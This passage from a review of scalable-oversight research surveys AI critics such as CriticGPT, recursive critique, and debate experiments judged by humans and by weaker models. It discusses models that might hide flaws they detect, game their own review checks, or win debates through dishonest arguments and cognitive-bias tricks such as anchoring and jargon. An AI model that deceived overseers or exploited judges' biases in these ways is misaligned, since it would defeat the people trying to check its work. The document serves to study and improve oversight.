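The difference between detecting and stating a flaw matters for *informed oversight*, one of the two problems Christiano proposed to solve in response to objection 4. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that the problem is hard even when the overseer is smarter than the model. A model that maximises the overseer's rating does what the overseer wants only if it can't predict where the rating is wrong. If the model can detect a flaw that the overseer can't detect even with the model's critiques, it can predict a mistake in its own reward. Training may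 then make such flawed answers more common.

Asking the model to explain its own work may not solve this. The model could be rewarded for the overseer's rating plus how informative its explanation is. But, as Saunders pointed out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, the two rewards conflict whenever a good explanation would lower the rating. A critic can avoid this conflict if it is rewarded for finding flaws, regardless of how well the answer scores.

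The result with summaries is only weak evidence that models fail to report flaws they have detected. These models learned by imitation, so their training didn't reward them for concealing flaws. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that a model might rate summaries partly by writing style, because it has learned that some labellers' work tends to get more criticism. It could then give a summary a low rating without having found a flaw in it.

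A critic that stated every flaw it detected would still not fully answer objection 4. Yudkowsky was worried about side effects that nobody had thought to test for, and a model that learns to rate answers from labellers' marks learns mostly about flaws that labellers notice. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security hole that nobody has discovered. No labeller would mark code down for it, so a model trained on labellers' marks would not learn to avoid it. A critic trained to make complaints that people can verify might still describe the hole, and people could then confirm that it exists. This seems to me a good reason to hope that critique can help an overseer find flaws that people don't already know about, but the summarisation experiments did not test it.

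### Training a critic on planted bugs

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed computer code. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only if they were inside a folder called /safedir. It checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also open a file in a folder called /safedir2. CriticGPT's review identified this flaw, but it also criticised the program for only being able to read files, although nobody had asked for it to write them.

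To train CriticGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

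The planted bugs made the rankings more reliable. When contractors ranked critiques of unaltered code, they often disagreed about which was better, and critics trained only on those rankings did much worse. This suggests a way to train a critic for problems that the overseer can't find unaided, since planting a flaw is easier than finding one. But the planted flaws have to resemble the ones that models make. CriticGPT learned to ignore types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and nobody can plant the unforeseen side effects described in objection 4.

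CriticGPT did better than contractors who had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent around 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred the model's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and another contractor had already caught. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries. They expect that some people could still beat the models.

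The critic also found problems that people had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, they showed the critique to another reviewer, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of supposedly flawless answers similarly poorly. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, but flagging answers worth a second look is useful in itself.

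### Thoroughness and false alarms

A critic that lists more problems catches more real bugs, but it also invents more bugs and raises more trivial complaints. CriticGPT has a setting that controls this trade-off. For each piece of code, a search produces 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

r + λn

where r is the predicted quality of the critique, n is the number of passages it comments on, and λ is a bonus for each one. A larger λ gives a more thorough critique with more false alarms.

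McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their edited reviews were about as thorough as the critic's and much more thorough than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's reviews, though more than those of unaided contractors. The critic alone did not match this combination of thoroughness and precision at any value of λ. This is roughly how amplification is meant to work, with the model finding problems and the person rejecting those that aren't real.

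McAleese and colleagues also tested critiques on hard programming-contest problems with known right answers. For each problem, they found one solution that passed all the automatic tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which was correct, without running the code, and critiques did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to find a passing one but only one critique for each solution. The critic was also an early version without the search. Still, this is the CriticGPT experiment closest to an overseer's real position, since the contractors could hardly judge the code unaided and had to reach a verdict on the whole solution.

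The experiments also did not include the step that amplification is meant to support, which is training a coding model on the contractors' assisted judgements. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but they note that a critic may introduce consistent biases of its own. These results don't test Objection 3, which is about what happens when a model trains against such biases.

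To test what a model can detect, researchers trained models to say whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. So the performance of a model that labels answers good or bad is not a reliable upper limit on what a critic can find, which makes it harder to measure how much a critic leaves out.

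### Critiques of critiques

If critiques become too hard for a person to check, another model could criticise the critiques. Adding levels helps only if each new critique is easier to judge than the one it criticises.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) first tested this on people judging other people's work. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. A participant writing a critique saw two other people's worked answers, then chose an answer and gave reasons. A participant at the next level saw the same two answers and two critiques of them, and also chose an answer, so every level produced an answer that could be right or wrong.

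A critique of critiques draws on five pieces of work, counting itself, so Wen and colleagues compared it with a majority vote among five separate answers to see whether the levels of critique add anything beyond extra effort.

| Examination questions | One person's answer | Majority of five answers | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 90.6% |
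| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil-service test | 69.7% | 83.6% | 85.9% |

The critique of critiques did best in every row, but much of its lead over a single answer came from having more people work on the question. There were only 64 questions of each type, so one question is worth about 1.6 percentage points. The lead over voting was largest in mathematics, at between five and six questions, and was one or two questions on the visual puzzles and the civil-service test. Participants also tended to finish faster and feel more confident at higher levels, although in mathematics they took slightly longer.

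In the second experiment, people judged the work of Qwen2.5 models on harder questions. On the mathematics questions, participants working alone got 43.8% right and the larger model got 63.3%. Participants who saw two of the model's answers got 68.8%. Adding the model's critiques raised this to 70.3%, but adding its critiques of those critiques lowered it to 65.6%. On the English questions, participants working alone got 34.4% and the model got 65.6%. Participants got 67.2% with two answers, 64.1% with critiques added, and 71.9% with critiques of critiques. Seeing two answers clearly helped participants, who were weaker than the model on their own. The further critiques made small differences in both directions, so they give little support to the idea that judging keeps getting easier with each level of critique.

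Wen and colleagues also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. This is reasonable for comparing levels, but it excludes cases where the model makes the same mistake every time. In those cases, two of its answers will usually agree, so a person comparing them has no disagreement to investigate.

When models criticised their own answers and critiques in the same way, higher levels of critique mostly brought little or no improvement. The problem was worst when both answers were wrong. In those cases, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached the right answer on its first critique only 1.1% of the time, and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model did so 13.6% of the time. When exactly one answer was right, Qwen chose it 55.5% of the time and Gemma 42.3%. These models were small even for early 2025, and Wen and colleagues had not trained them to criticise, so current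 models may well do better.

### Critics in everyday use

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model critic that reviews every *pull request* (a proposed change to shared code) at OpenAI. As of October 2025, it also reviewed more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Unlike CriticGPT, which saw only a short piece of code, this critic can search the whole codebase and run programs. In tests with GPT-5, this access helped the critic find more of the serious problems and raise fewer false alarms.

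Inside OpenAI, programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues set it to say less than it could, because programmers ignore a reviewer that often wastes their time. If p is the chance that a comment is correct, the comment is worth making when

p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

is greater than zero. For example, suppose a real bug would cost an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm costs another ten. Then the reviewer should comment whenever p is above about 21%. If missing a flaw would be catastrophic, it should comment at much lower probabilities. An overseer worried about hidden sabotage would therefore want a different setting from the one that suits a busy programmer. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar distinction, and use more sensitive checks when training models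 than when reviewing people's work.

Anthropic has a similar product, in which several agents look for bugs in parallel and then check the findings to remove false alarms, according to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. A form of criticising critiques is therefore already in commercial use. The reviewer finds problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, and engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted it. Anthropic's *Code Review* explains that the findings neither approve nor block a change, so people still decide what to accept.

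These are the companies' own figures, and they mostly measure whether people find the comments useful. They show that critics save reviewers work on real code, which was much less certain in 2022, but not how many bugs the critics miss. Trębacz and colleagues measured how many known bugs their reviewer finds, but only for bugs that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. It found fewer in code by Codex, OpenAI's coding model, than in code by people, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computation.

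That difference matters because the same model writes the code and reviews it. Programmers act on 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues regard these figures as similar and take them as a sign that oversight is not getting much weaker. They also watch for the model learning to game its own checks, but say there is no clean way to measure this directly. The share of comments that people act on can't show whether this is happening, because the model doesn't comment on bugs it has learned to overlook.

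## Debates judged by people

In a debate, unlike in a critique, the other side can reply. But a person can also learn a lot just by questioning a model, so debate has to improve on questioning by enough to justify the extra effort.

### Questioning an unreliable assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version of the sandwiching experiment, which nobody had tried before. They gave people hard four-option multiple-choice questions and let them chat with an assistant built by Anthropic that often made mistakes. One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects, and the other answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and another 100 without it.

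| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, using the best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone and much higher than people without it, so they must have caught some of its mistakes. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option in a fresh conversation and looked for inconsistencies. For questions about the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then found it in the text.

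Each group had only five people, and Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each because that person scored so high alone (84% and 89%) that the model could add little. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a real overseer would not see, although their accuracy barely improved over time.

More worryingly, the assistant made people too confident. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the four participants' combined vote had 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time. This assistant had been trained to be helpful, and nobody had told it to argue for a wrong answer, as debate requires of one side.

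### Arguments beside the passage

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues at New York University tested debate on the same collection of stories, QuALITY. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, using up to three short quotations. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

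The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with each story. In different rounds they saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with the quotations and arguments. On the largest group of questions, they got 68.0% right with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with the arguments as well. On the other questions, too, quotations helped and arguments added nothing further. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, nearly a quarter said they had ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them.

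The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so a misleading one went unanswered. To fix this, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired ten writers to add counter-arguments. They also kept only the best 16 of 32 candidate judges and allowed them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with just the story and quotations, 72.8% with one round of arguments, and 72.2% with the counter-arguments as well. The differences are too small to mean much, but they count against debate. Under a new scoring rule that made abstaining the better choice for judges less than 75% sure, they chose wrongly about 13% of the time with or without the arguments.

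### Hiding the passage

Debate first succeeded in an experiment where judges could not read the story themselves. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, 12 of them from the university's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including 250 of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop.

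Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one expert argues for one answer and nobody opposes them. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. They had almost nothing to go on beforehand, and in 91% of debates they initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or contained mistakes.

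The judges' scoring rule shows another advantage of debate. A judge who gave probability p to the right answer after t extra rounds scored

log₂(p) − 0.05t

A judge who stops at once and says 50% scores −1. After two extra rounds, a judge who gives 95% to the right answer scores about −0.17, and one who gives 95% to the wrong answer scores about −4.4. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. By this measure, consultancy was worse than no help, because judges would have scored higher on average by saying 50% and stopping at once. They were right more often than chance, but they lost more points through confident mistakes and extra rounds than they gained by being right.

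Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of the consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. Judges who got a debate wrong had often stopped too soon. A quarter of them stopped after one round, before either side could reply. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Michael and colleagues take this as a reason for optimism because better debaters would miss less, although better debaters would also be better at lying.

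They also tried GPT-4 in place of the human experts, and debate gave no benefit. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. An opponent is most useful when the judge would otherwise be deceived, and GPT-4 seldom deceived judges. When it acted as consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one. The comparison of debate and consultancy with human experts is also slightly confounded, because the researchers introduced consultancy several months into the project and the participants changed over time.

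### More persuasive debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models helped judges reach correct answers. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy that had not seen the story under debate chose the version most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, and the software marked quotations as verified if they matched the text.

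After training and testing 30 people, Khan and colleagues kept 21 as judges and collected 953 judgements in the final phase. People were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with consultancy, and 88% with debate. Models acting as judges scored 48%, 54% and 76% in the same three conditions. In an earlier study, people who could read the story scored 89%, though Khan and colleagues expect such readers to do better on this clearer set of questions. The human judges could also tell fairly well when they were likely to be right. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and got 94% of those right.

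Khan and colleagues then asked what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They ran a tournament among 20 versions of several models, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and rated them as chess players are rated. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of debates. Each debater also got separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. Debaters were more persuasive with the right answer, and the difference grew as their overall rating rose. When copies of the same model debated each other, judges were more accurate if the model was more persuasive. With consultants, the opposite happened. The more persuasive they became, the less accurate the judge was.

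This is good evidence against a simple version of objection 3, which says that selecting for a judge's approval will produce answers that trick the judge. Here, selecting for approval improved accuracy, provided that an equally skilled opponent argued the other side. But choosing the best of 16 arguments is much weaker pressure than training a model for many thousands of steps. The models' earlier training had also encouraged honesty, so they may have been unusually bad at defending falsehoods. And the trend comes only from model judges, since Khan and colleagues did not repeat the tournament with people.

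| Study | Judge's access to the story | Sample | Baseline | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | 194 judges | 73.3% (story and quotations) | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to 5 minutes | 16 judges | 74.8% (story and quotations) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Debaters' quotations only | 250 debates and consultancies | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
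| Khan and colleagues, model debaters | Debaters' quotations only | 21 judges, 953 judgements | 78% (consultancy); 60% (question only) | 88% |

### Why the later debates helped

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had failed. Their debates had no fixed end, so a debater could never count on a lie going unanswered. Their judges could also ask questions, and could not look at the story.

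Later results count against the first two explanations. Khan and colleagues' debates had a fixed length and still helped. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read the transcript. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since questions let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure of. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two, though the debaters in that study had been trained to debate.

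That leaves the hidden story as the most likely explanation. Someone who can search the text needs arguments about it less, and reading those arguments takes time away from searching. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as the debaters' skill, so this isn't certain.

The baseline also changed between the earlier and later experiments, which exaggerates the difference between their results. Parrish and colleagues gave the baseline group the quotations that both sides had picked, so they measured only what the arguments added. In consultancy, the later baseline, the judge sees quotations from only one side, which is the wrong side half the time. Debate can therefore beat consultancy just because the judge sees both sides' quotations, even if the arguments add nothing.

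Consultancy is a deliberately harsh baseline, which Michael and colleagues describe as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback. The consultant argues for the right answer only half the time, and a real assistant might do so far more often. Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy therefore shows that an opponent protects the judge from a dishonest expert, but not that debate beats asking a fairly honest model.

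### What a verified quotation can settle

In all these debates, the judge was weaker only because of an *information gap*, meaning that the debaters had read something the judge had not. One of the stories is about an alien ship that carries off its passengers, and the question is what the ship mainly wants. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. A writer defending the wrong answer argues that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged. The reply quotes the ship telling the passengers that its masters only want to question and examine them.

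A judge who has never seen the story can understand that quotation as well as the debater can, so the judge was missing only the sentence itself. By contrast, someone overseeing a plan to secure a large computer network might read every line of the plan and still not know whether it is safe. This is an *ability gap*, and an honest debater may have no line to quote that would close it.

The judge also knew that the quotations were real. Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell. The judge could trust the software that checked the quotations, and building it did not require solving an alignment problem. A judge can similarly check claims about a computer program by running it. It is much less clear how a judge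 could verify evidence about the long-term effects of a policy.

Finally, the questions could be answered from a small amount of text. Readers with unlimited time had all agreed on the answers, and Michael and colleagues' debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. This is encouraging for questions whose answers lie in a few places in a huge body of text. But Michael and colleagues note that some expertise, such as intuition built up from many examples, may not consist of a few facts that anyone can cite.

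The judge in these debates no longer has to read the story, but instead needs small pieces of evidence that they can both trust and understand. This is clearly an easier problem for a reading test, though it might not be for the tasks that Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

### Debates without a hidden text

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested people in a setting closer to real oversight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of specific claims, one true and one false, on each of ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters knew more than the judges, but there was no hidden passage and no software to verify quotations.

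The study includes 507 human judgements across five experiments. Participants chose a claim, read a debate or a consultancy, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken view of the general subject, such as thinking that supersonic airliners never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not meaningfully change after a consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

The gain from debate is statistically significant but should be interpreted cautiously. The percentages fit a group of about 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. Before either group had read anything, the debate group's accuracy was ten points lower than the consultancy group's. If some of that gap was bad luck, the debate group's accuracy would have risen a little even if people had simply guessed again. Its final accuracy was about nine points higher than the consultancy group's,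 but with groups this small, that difference could easily be chance.

The final accuracy is also low. Judges who had read a debate did only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges reached 88%. The studies differ in many ways, but this gap is roughly what one would expect if verified quotations accounted for much of the judges' accuracy in the reading tests.

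Combining several judges helped somewhat. When groups voted, with more confident members' votes counting for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Confident verdicts were also more often right. In the pooled data from two of the experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about 28% of verdicts were that confident.

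Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with models as judges. In one version, the models answered from their own knowledge. In another, their instructions gave them a general belief about the subject. This belief was true for half the judges and false for the other half, so average accuracy started near 50%.

| Judge | Own knowledge: before debate | After | Assigned belief: before debate | After |
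|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | 52% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 53% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | 54% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | 52% | 51% |

Only three of these changes are statistically significant, and all are gains. GPT-5.2 improved when using its own knowledge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved with assigned beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse with debate and got significantly worse with consultancy. Three much smaller open models lost accuracy when they judged from their own knowledge. The worst, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%.

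The contrast in the paper's title refers to how much the judges improved, not how accurate they were. When they used their own knowledge, the five models in the table finished with 79% to 96% of answers right, far above the people. They had probably seen many of these facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate and might be persuaded to abandon a right answer. Assigned beliefs are a poor substitute for ignorance. Carro and colleagues told the judges both to answer sincerely from the assigned view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons, and a model may resolve that conflict by following the first instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 judges assigned a false belief went from 13% right to 8% after reading a debate.

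Increasing panels of model judges from three to seven gave no reliable improvement, and requiring copies of the same model to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. But in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Those judges were also assigned different personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

### Debaters who exploit biases

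Carro and colleagues' debaters had no instructions to use rhetorical tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, another study from October 2026, built the tricks in. Models debated four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement:

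- *anchoring*, or giving too much weight to whatever one hears first;
- a preference for longer answers;
- failure to notice logical fallacies;
- a tendency to mistake jargon for expertise.

They did this for both the true and the false side, which gave 64 altered debates and four originals. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. If judges would otherwise split evenly, about 59% would choose the side that used one of these styles. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant separately, so the study doesn't show which of them works. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the altered side, and they were less likely to choose it than the others were (48% against 63%).

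Two features of the design probably make the effect larger than it would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy that the researchers had added later. Pointing out such flaws is the main reason to have an opponent, so the experiment is closer to a test of persuasion than a full test of debate.

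Judges were also more accurate when the true side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. It may be partly due to the stories themselves, because the speaking order never changed within a story and there were only two stories of each kind.

These two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues compared debates with each other and did not ask for a verdict beforehand, so their results can't show whether the judges would have done better without a debate. A debate could easily leave people better informed on average and still favor the side with the more impressive jargon.

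The conflict would be real if tricks helped the false side more than the true one. Liu and colleagues' main result doesn't settle this, because it combines results for both sides. If the tricks help both sides equally and both use them, much of the effect may cancel out. Khan and colleagues found that extra persuasiveness helped the true side more, but their debaters had verified quotations and were free to find whatever arguments worked best. Liu and colleagues chose the tricks in advance and told the models to use them. Their study shows that human judges have weaknesses a debater could exploit, but not that a debater rewarded for winning would learn to exploit them.

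## Debates judged by weaker models

In most of the debates that clearly helped judges, the debaters quoted from a text that the judges could not see. Researchers study a gap in ability instead by having a weaker language model judge the arguments of stronger ones, on questions that all of the models can read in full.

Model judges are cheap, and researchers can swap in a stronger or weaker one while leaving the debates unchanged. But a weak model is a poor substitute for a human judge. It may be able to answer the question correctly without the debate, as the judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments often could, and its developers have trained it mostly to answer questions and seldom to weigh two sides of an argument. We therefore learn more from these experiments about what a judge needs to benefit from debate than about how much a person would benefit.

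### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 two-option questions from each. Three tasks used an article that the judge could not see, as in the reading experiments. Five had no hidden text and covered mathematics, logic, exam subjects, hard science and common misconceptions. The ninth included pictures. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did all the debating in the main experiments. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B.

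Overall, judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all three types of task. But consultancy is hard on the judge, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. When nothing is hidden from the judge, it can answer the question alone, and debate should at least do better than that.

On the five tasks without hidden text or pictures, debate mostly didn't help the judges. The two judges of intermediate strength come closest to real oversight. Of these, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro both did worse with debate, but Kenton and colleagues put little weight on those results, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn from the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debaters no stronger than itself.

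On the tasks with a hidden article, debate helped every judge except Gemma. All four judges did better still when they were given the article, so even a weak model made better use of the information by reading it directly than by following two stronger models' arguments.

Judges were about as accurate after one round of debate as after three, and choosing the most persuasive of four candidate arguments did not help. Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict tended to make the verdict less accurate, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. More persuasive debaters did lead to more accurate verdicts, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found, and there was little sign of it on the tasks without hidden text.

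Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. Twelve came from a logic task, in which the judge receives a list of invented facts and has to say which of two chains of reasoning follows from them. In 11 of these, the judge itself made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use this, and an honest debater can't do much about that. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions, and the most frequent problem was an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer.

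### When the debater chooses its side

In ordinary use, a model gives its own best answer, and the overseer has to notice when that answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues imitated this by looking only at cases where the model had to defend the answer it would have chosen anyway. They called this *open consultancy* when the model had no opponent and *open debate* when it had one. The model's choice was right on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of those without one, and 71% of those with pictures.

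In open consultancy, wrong consultants convinced the judge about as well as right ones did. In open debate, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones, and these effects can cancel out in the overall accuracy.

- Without an opponent, the judge accepts 80 of the 84 right answers and 14 of the 16 wrong ones. It has judged 80 + 2 = 82 answers correctly.
- With an opponent, the judge accepts 74 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. It has judged 74 + 8 = 82 correctly.

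The two judges are equally accurate, but if developers train the model on their verdicts, the first rewards 14 mistakes and the second only 8. Rewarding a mistake is usually worse than withholding reward from a good answer, because it teaches the model to repeat the mistake. So debate may be more useful for training than its accuracy suggests. In the actual results, on tasks with no hidden article, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with and without an opponent. For weaker judges, adding an opponent gave this protection but lowered accuracy.

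### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the opponent choose its side too. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, answers a question and defends its answer. A second copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees and gives its reasons. A weaker model from the same developer then judges whether the answer is correct. The baseline, open consultancy, is the same procedure without a critic.

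The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Both kinds of task have an automatic check for correctness, which the judge could not use.

The measure is *macro-F1*. Plain accuracy would flatter a judge that approves everything, since it would score 70% whenever 70% of the answers are correct. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "wrong", one instead calculates

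F1 = 2h / (2h + m + a)

where h is the number of times the judge gave that verdict rightly, m is the number of times it should have given it but didn't, and a is the number of times it gave it wrongly. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. A judge that approves everything gets 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
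|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

Only the first three changes are statistically significant. The gain for the larger Qwen models depends on the judge's instructions, which told it to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to construct its own test of the answer. These instructions lowered the judge's score in consultancy, apparently because it overruled correct answers. Without them, the consultancy score rose and the gain from debate shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure.

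Macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split, so even a judge that guesses at random can raise its score by rejecting answers more often. This bias doesn't seem to explain these gains. In the three successful pairings, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct answers that the judge rejected stayed roughly the same. If the judge had only become more likely to reject any answer, it would have rejected more correct ones too.

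Elasky and colleagues also tried leaving out the later speeches, so that the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time, and its score did not change measurably. The gain therefore came from a single independent critique. This supports using a critic model, as in the previous experiments, more than it supports debate between opponents who are each trying to win. Further rounds may matter more under training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra turn helped a weakened judge once the debaters had trained against it.

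The critic's benefit also wasn't just a result of using more computation. On the programming problems, the researchers replaced the critic with a second consultant that wrote and defended its own answer. The second consultant did not significantly help the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

### What makes a critic useful

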